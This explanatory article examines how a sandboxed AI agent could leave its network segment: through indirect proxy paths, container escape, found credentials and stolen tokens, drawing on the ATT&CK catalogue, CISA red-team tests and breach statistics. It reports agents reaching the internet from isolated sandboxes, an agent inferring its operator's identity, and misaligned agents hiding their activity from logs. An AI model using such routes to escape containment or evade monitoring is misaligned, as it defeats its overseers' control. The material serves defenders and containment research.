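# How a contained AI agent could move out of its network segment

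## What a network segment is and what counts as leaving it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line. Much of its work is writing code and running it before anyone has read it. Developers therefore usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. They often put the sandbox in a network segment, a part of a network where rules limit the connections to other parts. Developers who do this assume that the agent cannot reach anything else. That assumption failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet from sandboxes without internet access, as OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

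Ordinary network security covers how such an assumption can fail, and most of its vocabulary is older than AI agents. But news reports use "escape" for several different events, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing against another.

### Segments, firewalls and proxies

On an undivided network, any machine can try to connect to any other. Segmentation divides the network into pieces that each behave like a separate network, usually with related machines grouped together. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), contrasts coarse and fine segmentation. In the coarse version, all the servers in a data centre might share one segment, so an intruder who has taken over any staff computer might be able to reach every server. In the fine version, called microsegmentation, each server can communicate only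 with the servers its job requires.

A firewall usually enforces the segment's boundary. Scarfone and Hoffman, in *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, define a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with differing levels of security. A simple firewall checks a connection's source, destination and type of service, then passes or drops it. Administrators can allow everything except what they list, or block everything except what they list, which is called "deny by default". Rules can also depend on direction. A rule may let machine A open a connection to machine B without letting B open one to A, though B can still reply over a connection that A has opened. Outbound access is the ability to open connections from a segment to the internet or another network, and it is what a contained agent most often lacks.

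Few segments are completely closed, because the programs inside need something from outside. The common compromise is a proxy, a server that takes a request from a machine, opens its own connection to the destination and returns the answer. A package server does the same for software packages, which it fetches and stores so that other machines need not contact the internet. Both kinds of server have, by design, a permitted connection on each side of a boundary, so they can form an indirect path, a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted system that can reach it.

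### Virtual machines, containers and clusters

A sandbox is normally a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system. A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines on physical hardware. A container is a lighter alternative that packages a program with its own files and its own restricted view of the system. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, called the host.

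Neither technique isolates perfectly. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of the two, attributes this to the fact that any guest shares the host's processor and memory, and a container shares the kernel too. *TID-207*, an entry on container escape in one of the public threat catalogues maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes how, as a result, a single flaw in what the kernel exposes, or one overly broad permission, can be enough to let code out of a container and onto the host.

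Organisations that run many containers do so on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. The usual software for this is Kubernetes, which places containers in small units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod with no rules written for it can by default open connections to anywhere and accept them from anywhere. Once rules exist, a connection between two pods must be allowed by both the sender's outbound rules and the receiver's inbound ones. But the rules have no effect unless the cluster's networking software enforces them, and they never block traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on. So a defender who knows only that an agent runs in its own container knows very little about which segment it is in, or whether it is in one.

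### Credentials and service accounts

A firewall controls whether a connection can open. What the agent can do over that connection depends on credentials, which are anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key or access token. A service account is an identity that a program uses, with its own credentials and rights. An agent that installs software might hold a key to the package server's service account, and the server cannot verify that the holder of a valid key is the program that should have it.

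This is why security engineers recommend least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the rights its work needs. It is also why security doctrine has shifted from protecting network segments toward protecting individual resources, the emphasis of *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If a database accepts requests from every machine in its segment without a credential, an intruder who gets into the segment can use the database too. If it requires a credential from everyone, the intruder also needs one, and a stolen credential may be enough. Segments still limit where a stolen credential can be used from, and CISA recommends combining the two approaches.

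### Three boundaries

In many set-ups, the AI model runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an account by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of its tools for testing agents, describes a typical design in which the model and the program that controls the test are both outside, and the program sends the model's commands into the sandbox to run. Such an agent "gets out" when its commands take effect somewhere they should not, even though the model itself has not moved.

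An agent leaves a sandbox for its host when it crosses from the container or virtual machine to the computer that runs it. MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) gives this event its standard name. Suppose an administrator mistakenly shares one of the host's folders with a container, and an agent inside reads the host's files through it. The agent has reached the host, but it can only read that folder, and if the host has no network connection, the agent can go no further. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a benchmark that relies on the same separation. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out of the container is still cut off from real infrastructure.

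Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system, such as the host, than one was given. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* lists the administrator account of a single machine among the usual targets. If a developer runs an agent directly on an office server, without a sandbox, under an account that can edit only one project, a flaw in the operating system could let the agent become administrator. It would not have escaped a sandbox, since there was none, and every firewall between the server and the rest of the network would still be in place. Reports also confuse administrator rights inside a container with administrator rights on the host. An agent may be given full control of its container from the start and still have no control of the host.

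Moving from one network segment to another is a form of lateral movement, which means going from one compromised system to others in the same or a connected network. MITRE notes that intruders may do this with legitimate credentials and the network's ordinary tools. Imagine an agent in a sound container, with modest rights, that finds a database password in a configuration file. The firewall allows connections from its segment to the database's segment, because another program needs them, and the agent logs in. No sandbox has broken and nobody's rights on any host have changed. Yet this may be the most serious of the three examples, since the database holds the data. (Had the database stood in the agent's own segment, the login would still be lateral movement, but no segment boundary would have been crossed.)

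Escaping a container and leaving a network segment are separate events, but the first can make the second easier. MITRE lists lateral movement among the things an intruder may do after reaching a host. The host may have network connections that the container lacked. If the host enforces the network rules, as in one type of segmentation CISA lists, an administrator on that host may be able to change them. CISA tells planners to work out how an adversary could bypass each form of segmentation, so that they can at least monitor what they cannot block.

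An agent may also get a proxy to forward a request that the proxy should have blocked, which fits none of the three neatly. The agent's traffic has then left the segment, violating any rule of "no internet access", though its code is still running in the sandbox and it controls no other machine.

### The parts of the threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker has, what it wants and what obstacles it faces. For a contained agent, it needs to cover where the agent starts, which services it can reach, which credentials it holds, what it is trying to do and what defenders can see.

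*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind AISI's benchmark, states most of these for its tests. The agent starts with a command line inside a Linux container, usually with administrator rights in that container. It can reach both the host and the internet over the network. It knows that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out, but not which weakness the testers have planted. The set-up has no monitoring, logging or intrusion detection, so the agent doesn't need stealth. Attacks on the hypervisor or the hardware are out of scope, as are attempts to persuade a human to help.

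Because the agent already has internet access, success in these tests is evidence about the boundary between container and host, but little evidence about network segments. Marchand and colleagues point out that a human intruder must first find a way to run code on the victim's machines, whereas an agent's operator gives it that ability on purpose.

The list of reachable services has to include routine ones such as package servers, proxies and the service that translates names into network addresses. Kubernetes' documentation warns that a rule refusing all outbound traffic also blocks this lookup service, so administrators whose programs need it must add an exception. An agent can also learn, without crossing a boundary, the kind of thing that someone planning to cross one would want to know. In one experiment, AISI blocked all external access from a sandbox except for internal proxies to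 language models, and asked an agent called OpenClaw to explore. From traces such as domain names in the network configuration, the agent identified the institute, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud set-up.

An agent can use both the credentials its operator gives it and any others it can find, such as passwords in files or keys left over from earlier work. The second group is harder to list, but an inventory that omits it will understate what the agent can do.

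Defenders' ability to see what an agent did depends on which records they keep. A firewall can log connections, a server can log requests, and the agent's operator can keep its commands and written reasoning. None of this logging is automatic. Kubernetes' built-in network rules, for instance, offer no way to log which connections they blocked or allowed. Valid credentials make an agent harder to detect, because its login with a password it should not have looks much like a login by the program that should have it.

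### Finishing a task and wanting to escape

The agent's aim is the part of the model that attracts the most public attention. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that depends on a missing file. The file is on the internet, which the sandbox can't access, so the agent looks for a way around the restriction only to get the file. Another agent might try to leave to avoid supervision or to keep running somewhere its operators can't stop it. AISI makes a similar distinction between agents that damage infrastructure by accident and misaligned agents that might actively attack their sandboxes. When it released its toolkit, it called accidental damage its primary concern.

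The difference between the two agents has little effect on network containment. Both start in the same place with the same permitted connections and credentials, and a firewall rule does not depend on why a connection was attempted, so any route to the internet is available to both. Marchand and colleagues treat risk as a product of capability and intent, but in their tests they tell the agent to escape, which removes intent as a variable. This is a reasonable way to study the barrier, though it does not show how often an agent would try to escape without the instruction.

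The agent's aim still matters in other parts of the threat model. An agent that wants one file may stop once it has the file, and giving it the file or letting it report that the task is impossible may remove the problem. An agent that wants to escape has reason to hide what it is doing, so logs and its written reasoning are less reliable evidence. A defender who plans only for the first kind of agent can therefore have sound network rules but inadequate monitoring.

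### An example with four systems

An invented company runs an agent in a sandbox. It also has a package server and an internal database of customer records, and the fourth system is the internet. Its firewall denies by default and permits three connections:

```
sandbox         →  package server
package server  →  internet
database        →  package server
```

The sandbox needs packages, the package server needs somewhere to get them, and the database machine fetches its software updates from the package server. Each arrow shows which side may open a connection; replies can come back along it. In mathematical terms this is a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Write S, P, D and I for the sandbox, package server, database and internet, and the set of arrows is

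E = {(S, P), (P, I), (D, P)}.

Four systems allow 4 × 3 = 12 possible arrows, so the firewall refuses the other nine. One of the nine is (S, I), so the sandbox has no direct route to the internet. If an administrator tests the rule by trying to open a website from the sandbox, the attempt will fail, as intended.

But containment depends on which systems the sandbox can reach by following arrows one after another. An arrow leads from S to P, and another leads from P to I, so the sandbox has an indirect, two-step path to the internet. The company permits and needs both connections. The sandbox has no path to the database, because the only arrow touching D points away from it. So the sandbox can reach {P, I}, although the rule that names it lists only P.

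A path in the graph does not prove that an agent can use it. Whether the package server passes on anything other than package requests, for example, depends on its software and settings, which the graph leaves out. The absence of a path is stronger evidence, but only if the graph is complete, and often it is not. While building their benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered four ways out that they had not intended, two of which relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine. Standard software does not always trace the paths, either. Kubernetes, for example, has no built-in tool for working out what can reach what under its network rules.

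The graph can also change without anyone touching the sandbox. Suppose the company later starts keeping the package server's catalogue in the internal database, which adds the arrow (P, D). The sandbox's own rule hasn't changed, but the sandbox now has an indirect path to the customer records.

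## The documented ways intruders cross between segments

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, is the main public record of how intruders have followed such paths between segments. MITRE (2026) says it is based on real-world observations. It lists tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as stealing credentials, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. Version 20, the current version, was released on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its section on company networks contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques, and a separate section on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as power grids, contains 78 techniques. The new version also added techniques involving AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

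Lateral movement is one of the tactics, and MITRE's *Lateral Movement* notes that it often takes an intruder through several systems and accounts before the target. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of an earlier version, lists nine lateral movement techniques, named for what the intruder does. For containment, it is more useful to sort the known methods by what the intruder relies on, because a defender can take that away. This gives seven groups: valid credentials, stolen tokens, flaws in a reachable service, management systems, machines on two networks, trust between cloud and on-site systems, and removable media. The groups overlap, and one intrusion often uses several.

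### Credentials, tokens and software flaws

The simplest way across a boundary is to log in. Organisations often join their machines into a domain, where a central system manages identities and one set of credentials works on many machines. MITRE's *Remote Services* (2017) points out that an intruder who obtains such credentials can log in to many machines through the remote-access services that administrators use. On each machine, the intruder can then do whatever the account's owner could. MITRE's mitigations include requiring a second proof of identity besides the password (multi-factor login), letting fewer accounts use remote services, not reusing local administrator passwords, and turning off unneeded remote services. Multi-factor login helps less with service accounts, because a program running unattended has nobody to supply the second proof.

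The industrial section has its own entry, MITRE's *Remote Services* (2021), which states that intruders use remote services to move between network segments. One of its recent examples is a set of destructive attacks in Poland in 2025. The attackers entered through compromised devices at the network's edge, then used ordinary remote-access services to connect to other systems.

Intruders can also use stolen tokens. After a login, many systems issue a token or session cookie as proof that the user has already logged in. The system then accepts anyone who presents it, so an intruder can get past multi-factor login because the real user has already passed the check. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* records that the group Star Blizzard got into victims' email accounts this way, and recommends that browsers regularly delete long-lived cookies. MITRE also advises limiting how far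 credentials overlap between systems, so that one theft opens fewer of them. For tokens issued to applications, it recommends approving specific applications and blocking all others. MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* also recommends accepting logins only from trusted devices and using hardware keys that check the address of the site requesting the login. Hardware keys protect only the login, so they don't stop an intruder from using a token already stored on a machine the intruder can read.

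An intruder may be able to cross into another segment without a credential by exploiting a flaw in a service that the firewall lets them reach. This can give them control of the service, with the rights of the account it runs under. MITRE's *Exploitation of Remote Services* therefore recommends segmentation, to limit who can reach the service, and minimal rights for service accounts, to limit what an intruder can do after a successful attack. It also lists software that monitors for signs of exploitation, but warns that many such products may not work for every service. Limits on access and rights matter most against a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker when it is first exploited, because no update exists to fix it.

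### Systems that connect segments by design

Administrators of a large network usually install software and change settings from a central management system. This system needs high privileges on the machines it manages and permission to connect to them, whichever segment they are in. On a graph like the invented company's, it would have an arrow to almost everything. According to MITRE's *Software Deployment Tools* (2017), an intruder who gains access to such a system may be able to run code on every connected machine or wipe all their disks. Depending on the set-up, the intruder may need an administrator's credential, or an ordinary one may be enough.

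To protect management systems, MITRE recommends few administrators, multi-factor login, prompt updates and credentials that work nowhere else. If the system installs only digitally signed software, the signing key should be on a different machine, since an intruder who controls both can sign and install any software. MITRE also recommends firewalls around critical systems. These can keep the management system from reaching the most sensitive machines, but each exclusion makes the system less convenient for administrators.

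An intruder can use a machine connected to two networks to cross from one to the other, even if the firewall between them blocks all traffic. Some machines are connected this way on purpose, such as an engineer's workstation or a jump host, a machine that administrators must go through to reach a protected segment. MITRE's industrial entry gives examples of both deliberate and accidental connections. In a 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers went through one machine's database service and could then run code throughout the control network. In an attack on an industrial safety system, they came through jump hosts and badly configured firewalls. MITRE recommends having few such machines, minimizing their connections to outside networks, and routing traffic between office and industrial networks through a one-way buffer zone.

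ATT&CK puts proxies under a different tactic, command and control, which covers how intruders communicate with machines they have taken over. An agent that merely uses a package server to reach the internet may therefore not have moved laterally as ATT&CK defines it.

Cloud services create another connection that a diagram of the office network may omit. Many organisations let staff use one identity for both on-site and cloud systems. MITRE notes that an intruder who steals that identity on site may also be able to use it to enter cloud services that trust the domain. An intruder could also move from the cloud to the office, because administrators of some cloud management services can run scripts with the highest rights on office machines enrolled in them, according to MITRE. Neither route requires a firewall to fail. Most of the mitigations are the same as those for credentials and management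 systems, but organisations should also disable direct connections to cloud machines where they don't need them and regularly review the accounts they have given to outside providers.

Removable media, such as memory sticks, can carry malicious software to a network with no outside connection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre associated with MITRE, lists this under lateral movement. A person has to plug the device in on both sides, and the intruder gets code onto the isolated network but not necessarily a way to communicate with it. The usual defences are to restrict which devices people may plug in and to stop software on them from running automatically. An agent cannot carry a memory stick, so this group of methods matters least for containment, unless a person helps.

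### A red-team test of an infrastructure operator

A red team attacks an organisation, with its consent, to test its defences. CISA ran such a test for about three months on an American critical infrastructure operator, at the operator's request. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, November 2024) describes the test in unusual detail but does not name the operator.

The team began outside the network with no inside knowledge. It sent deceptive emails to 13 people, and one of them ran the malicious programs. A security product blocked the programs and raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then found a web server with outdated software and a hidden program that let the team run commands on the server. Someone had probably left the hidden program there after an earlier scheme in which the operator invited outsiders to report flaws. The operator's security staff had warned about the outdated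 software, and management had accepted the risk.

The web server stood in a demilitarised zone, an outer segment that separates publicly reachable machines from the internal network. Like a contained agent, the team could at this point run commands on one machine in a restricted segment. The web server's account had excessive rights, which let the team become administrator of the machine. The machine was attached to a file store containing the personal folders of hundreds of users. The operator had turned off a default protection to accommodate a few old systems, so an administrator of any attached machine could read the whole store. The team found 61 private keys and a file with a readable password there. Some of the keys belonged to two accounts with administrator rights on hundreds of servers. The team could log in with those keys because the firewall did not properly separate the outer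 zone from the internal network.

Most of the internal servers had no direct internet access, so the team sent its traffic out through an internal proxy that accepted requests from those servers. This is the same kind of indirect path as in the four-system example.

The team then got much further through management systems. One management server held a key that opened six sensitive business systems in six separate address ranges. About two weeks after first getting in, the team also took over a domain controller, the server that manages identities for a Windows domain. An unprotected certificate in the shared folders and weak separation between the Linux and Windows parts of the network helped it do this. From the domain controller, the team could reach nearly any Windows machine, including the servers that managed the others.

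The operator's representatives next gave the team four targets: a corporate outer zone, two further subnets, and an internal network containing industrial devices. The team reached the first three but never found a path to the industrial network. It entered a database that received readings from the industrial devices and opened a monitoring screen with credentials from a user's folder, but it found no way to take over the devices. The team also controlled several administrators' workstations and waited for weeks, hoping someone would carry one into a separate, more sensitive network. None connected back from there, either because the machines were never moved or because they could not connect out from where they were taken.

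This is evidence that separation held at the most important boundary, though the test had a time limit and the team may have missed a path. Good passwords also held. The team tried to recover the passwords of 115 service accounts and got none, so it relied on credentials that people had left readable.

The defenders detected much of the team's activity on Linux machines, but only after CISA had formally notified them of the weakness in the web server. They took the website off the public internet but left the server running. A week later they declared an incident, and over several weeks they reduced the team's access to four machines and delayed its access to many sensitive systems. They also caught the misuse of the management server, because they noticed that logins with its key came at odd times and lasted unusually long. In a real attack they would have had to shut down that server and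 hundreds of systems with it. They missed the team's movements on Windows machines. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would watch without blocking, so at least some of the later movement was unopposed.

CISA published another pair of tests in August 2026. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the teams used nearly identical methods at a water utility and a government-services organisation. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they gained full control of both domains and compromised both cloud environments. The government-services organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it, while the utility isolated affected machines within minutes. But Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) notes that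 after the utility quarantined the first intrusion, the team switched to an "assumed breach" exercise, which starts inside the network. The utility's result is therefore weak evidence of how easily an outsider gets in, and better evidence of what someone already inside can reach, which is the relevant case for an agent.

### From office to control room in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, cyber attacks cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, calls them the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power cuts. The US government attributes the attacks to Russian state hackers.

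The attackers started in the companies' office networks. They emailed documents that asked the reader to turn on macros, which are small programs built into office files. The macros then installed malicious software. SANS and E-ISAC observed no exploit code in the incident, because macros are an ordinary feature. The attackers then collected credentials and studied the networks. SANS and E-ISAC believe the attackers had been inside for more than six months before the power cut. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the likely first access to May 2014, about 19 months before the power cut.

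Operators controlled the substations' circuit breakers from a separate control network. The office network connected to it through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote access. The VPN appears to have had no two-factor login, so a stolen password would have been enough to get in. MITRE's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023) records that the attackers used valid accounts over VPN connections and through machines attached to two networks. MITRE also notes that control systems were visible from the office network, which would have helped the attackers choose their targets.

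On the afternoon of the attack, operators saw cursors moving across their screens and opening breakers, and could not regain control with their own mice and keyboards. At one company, staff disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using, and the attackers switched to another. The number of substations affected is uncertain. SANS and E-ISAC cited a public figure of at least 27 but thought it too low, and Idaho National Laboratory gives at least 57. Engineers restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. More than two months later, they were still operating breakers by hand because the attackers had also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations.

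SANS and E-ISAC recommend two-factor login for the VPN and a dedicated entry zone where defenders can monitor remote connections. They also suggest asking why each trusted path exists and removing those whose purpose doesn't justify the risk. Allowing only approved programs to run would not have prevented the final stage, since the attackers used remote-access software that the companies had approved. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* goes further and recommends hardware that passes data in only one direction wherever two-way traffic isn't needed. It also recommends that the operator control any necessary remote access and limit its duration.

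The evidence for this account is good but indirect. The American investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations and found that their stories agreed, but could not independently examine the technical evidence.

### What the catalogue cannot show

An ATT&CK entry is evidence that someone has used a technique, but it does not record how often intruders use it or how often it works. The number of examples under an entry does not measure these either. The entry on software deployment lists nine examples and the general entry on remote services lists seven, but this does not show that intruders abuse management systems more often than they log in remotely. ATT&CK also has narrower entries for particular remote services, and four of the seven examples are pieces of software, which any number of attackers might have used any number of times. A single attack can also account for many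 entries, as the 2015 Ukrainian attack does with 37 technique entries on MITRE's page about it.

The examples are also a skewed sample, because an intrusion can appear only if somebody notices it, investigates it and publishes the result. Valid credentials help intruders avoid notice, so the catalogue may under-represent the methods that work best. If CISA's team had been real criminals, their movement through the Windows machines might have left no public trace. Failures, such as the weeks the team spent waiting for a workstation to change networks, also tend to go unrecorded. For nearly every technique, the number of attempts is unknown, so the success rate can't be calculated.

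Similarly, the lists of mitigations include measures that should help, but not how much each one reduces the risk or how many organisations have it in place. Those figures have to come from incident statistics and tests of working networks.

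## How often credentials and misconfigurations open the way

The best public figures on how intruders use credentials come from companies that investigate breaches and government teams that test networks. People who cite these figures often confuse three quantities: the share of breaches that began with a stolen credential, the share of credentials that work on more than one system, and the share of networks where a reused credential leads into another segment. Investigators publish yearly figures on how breaches begin, and there is some evidence on password reuse, but no good public figure exists for how often reuse leads into another segment. The missing figure matters for containment because an agent starts inside the network.

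### How breaches begin

The broadest yearly collection of breach data is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, combines its own cases with data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and security firms. This edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. An incident counts as a breach only if an unauthorised party gained access to data, so an attack that only knocked a website offline would not count.

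Excluding staff errors and insiders' misuse of their access, exploited software flaws were the first known step in 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker manipulates someone in a live conversation with an invented story, as a separate first step. Pretexting often overlaps with credential abuse, which would have been 16% under the old method. The rise in exploited flaws may also be partly due to Verizon gathering more cases in bulk from large public extortion campaigns, since a campaign that uses one flaw against many victims enters the data many times.

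*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports proportions similar to Verizon's. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. Where investigators could identify the first step, it was an exploited flaw in 32% of cases and a stolen credential in 9%, down from 16% in 2024. Mandiant is not on Verizon's list of contributors, so its figures lend Verizon's some support, although both samples probably include victims of the same campaigns. The order reverses in cloud systems, where the first step was a stolen credential in 16% of Mandiant's cases and an exploited flaw in 6%.

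These percentages depend heavily on definitions. Mandiant typically records a stolen credential when the earliest evidence is a login with valid credentials, so a password stolen through an undetected phishing email could be counted here. But in another 10% of cases, a different intruder had already gained access, perhaps with a stolen password. Both companies also exclude cases with an unknown first step from their percentages. An ordinary-looking login leaves investigators little evidence, so the true share of stolen credentials could be higher than either figure.

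Government testers relied on credentials much more. In CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), valid accounts make up 41% of initial access. The results cover October 2022 to September 2023, the US fiscal year, and 145 assessments, or 143 according to CISA's announcement (2024). CISA labels its percentages "success rates", but they seem to be shares of all the successful techniques that the testers recorded. They can't be rates per assessment, because those for initial access add up to about 100% and the smallest, 0.31%, would be less than half of one assessment. The 41% therefore doesn't mean that valid accounts worked in 41% of networks or 41% of attempts. It also reflects the testers' choice of methods, which may differ from that of criminals.

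### What intruders use once inside

For a contained agent, the later stages of a breach are a better guide than the first step. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, and as the first step in about 13%. In the remaining 26% or so, intruders got in some other way and abused a credential later.

Flaws seem to matter less at this stage. In a closer study of how intruders gain rights, Verizon reports exploited flaws in 9% of incidents, though its next sentence implies 17%. It also sorted the ATT&CK techniques for stealing credentials or gaining rights by what would mitigate them. Managing permissions helps against about 65% of these techniques and software updates against about 10%. (This is a count of catalogue entries, so a rare technique weighs as much as a common one.)

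Mandiant reports the share of its investigations that involved each ATT&CK technique, which the ATT&CK catalogue doesn't include. Intruders moved between systems through remote services in 30.6% of investigations, used valid accounts in 17%, and used unprotected credentials in 10.4%. One investigation can count under several techniques.

"Network boundary bridging", in which an intruder takes over the firewall or router that separates two networks, appears in only 0.2% of cases, probably a single one. Intruders may cross between segments more often than this, because Mandiant would record a login over a permitted connection under remote services. The 30.6% figure for remote services isn't the rate of crossing either, because it also includes logins between two machines in the same segment.

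Software deployment tools accounted for about 1% of the lateral movement that CISA recorded in its 2023 assessments, but a single tool could give access to many machines, and that share doesn't measure how many.

Defenders often have little time to notice any of this. Mandiant put the median time from an intruder's arrival to detection at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It was 9 days when the organisation found the intruder itself, 25 when an outsider such as the police told it, and 122 in espionage cases. CISA's red team in the 2024 report needed about two weeks to take over a domain controller, roughly the median detection time. The medians exclude intrusions that nobody has detected yet.

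### Reused passwords and exposed tokens

Verizon found that, in the median organisation's directory of Windows accounts, about 6% of users had the same password as another user, and about 4% had a password that had already appeared in a known breach. Fewer than 1% had a password that broke the organisation's complexity rules. Users evidently follow the rules, but the rules don't stop them from choosing a complex password that attackers already have on a list.

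In an organisation with 1,000 accounts, 6% would be 60 people. This count does not measure how many systems one password gives access to, and it excludes passwords stored in programs and administrator passwords that several machines share outside the directory. Because a domain account works on many machines by design, a single stolen credential could give access to hundreds of servers even in a network with no password reuse.

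Leaked credentials are common, but their connection with later attacks is harder to establish. Verizon compared lists of ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials, including those taken by infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords. About 73% of the victims had a leak on record within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the attackers named them publicly. One would expect a leak in that period by chance, because small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or one every 52 days if spread evenly, and larger ones had about 20. The comparison shows that attackers had plenty of credentials to try, but it is only weak evidence that they used them.

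Tokens get less attention than passwords, and there is less public data about them. Mandiant found that intruders used application access tokens in 5.3% of its 2025 investigations. In one campaign that year, which Verizon also describes, attackers stole tokens belonging to customers of Drift, a sales application, and used them to take those customers' data from Salesforce, another company's platform. Mandiant also investigated QUIETVAULT, a malicious program that checked infected machines for AI command-line tools, used any it found to search for configuration files, and then tried to collect tokens for two services that developers use to share code. Many coding agents run on developers' machines, and an agent looking for a way to finish its task could come across the same files. OpenAI's agents found credentials during the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. None of this shows how many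 working tokens are exposed, because investigators count only the ones that somebody used.

The evidence on service accounts with too many rights is mostly indirect. Verizon calls excessive privileges in cloud systems a pervasive problem, but gives no figure for the share of service accounts that have more rights than they need. It found that half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems were still there after almost eight months, while half of the cases of missing or faulty multi-factor login were fixed in about a month. It is easy to see that an administrator account lacks a second login step, but to remove a permission safely, someone has to know that no program needs it. Verizon also notes that red teams often go after misconfigured service accounts with weak passwords, and expects agents to make such accounts more important.

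### Misconfiguration and missing segmentation

In October 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published a list of the ten misconfigurations that their teams found most often in large organisations. The list includes lack of network segmentation, default settings, poor separation of user and administrator rights, weak multi-factor login and poor handling of credentials. It is still a good summary of what testers look for, but it doesn't give the share of networks that had each misconfiguration.

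Later publications have not filled the gap. CISA's 2023 assessment results recommend segmentation against lateral movement, privilege escalation and exploration of the network by an intruder, but do not report how many of the assessed networks lacked it. CISA's later red-team reports give details but cover few organisations. The team in the 2024 report got past the boundary of the outer zone but not the one around the industrial devices. A network can thus be segmented at one boundary but not at another, and a survey question such as "do you use segmentation?" would miss the difference.

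Verizon reports that 97% of assessed devices failed a check on how many wrong passwords they accept before locking an account, and 90% failed a check for a minimum password length of 15 characters. These are strict standards, and a device that fails one may still have good passwords. The lockout result still matters for agents, because a program can keep guessing for as long as the system allows.

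Attack graphs come closest to measuring what an intruder can reach with a credential. They resemble the four-system graph of the invented company, but their arrows stand for permissions as well as connections. For example, one arrow might show that a user can change a group, and the next that the group's members can administer a server. In 16% of the organisations whose graphs Verizon examined, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of taking over an important administrator account or a key part of the infrastructure. That figure reflects excessive permissions and other weaknesses as well as reused credentials, and the target may be in the same segment as the starting point. Organisations that map their permissions this way are also probably not typical.

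Measuring how often a reused credential leads into another segment would require a representative sample of networks. In each one, researchers would have to know the firewall rules, take a credential from one segment and find out which systems in other segments accept it. Few organisations would allow this, and fewer would publish the result. It can't be measured from outside either, because internet scans don't reveal the rules between internal segments. They can find exposed devices, and Verizon used scans from 2025 to count between 45,000 and 50,000 outdated wireless modems with management pages open to anyone.

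### Who gets counted

Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns readers not to treat a share of breaches as a probability of being breached. Like ATT&CK's examples, the data include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. They also leave out attacks that failed. If a firewall stops an intruder before any data is lost, the case does not count as a breach, so breach statistics omit most cases where segmentation worked.

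Companies that respond to incidents see only the cases that clients bring them. Unit 42's *Incident Response Report* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers more than 750 major incidents in 2025, all of which had already escalated. It leaves out organisations that dealt with an intruder themselves or never noticed one. Unit 42 recommends limiting lateral movement through zero trust, which protects individual resources and which NIST also favours. The advice is sound, but Palo Alto Networks sells zero trust products. Vendors of segmentation products also run many of the surveys on how common segmentation is, and they benefit if readers think most networks need more of it. Their figures may be right, but readers should check who answered and how the survey defined segmentation.

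CISA has no product to sell, but it assesses organisations that have agreed to a test. CISA's *Cyber Assessments* lists federal agencies, private organisations, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and calls the recipient of the results the customer. Volunteers might have better security than average because they care about it, or worse because they suspect a problem. The group also changes from year to year, so a difference between the 112 assessments in fiscal year 2021 (CISA, 2022) and those in 2023 could come from which organisations were tested and not from any change in security.

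### One credential and fifty systems

Simple probability shows why even rare reuse can matter. Suppose an agent finds one credential and can reach n systems. Let p be the probability that any particular system accepts it. Each system refuses with probability 1 − p, and if the systems are independent, all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one accepts is therefore

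1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of n = 50 systems has a p = 2% chance of accepting a given credential, the chance that all 50 refuse it is 0.98^50, or about 36.4%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is about 63.6%. Both inputs are illustrative. The 2% does not come from Verizon's 6%, which counts users with matching passwords, not systems that accept a given credential.

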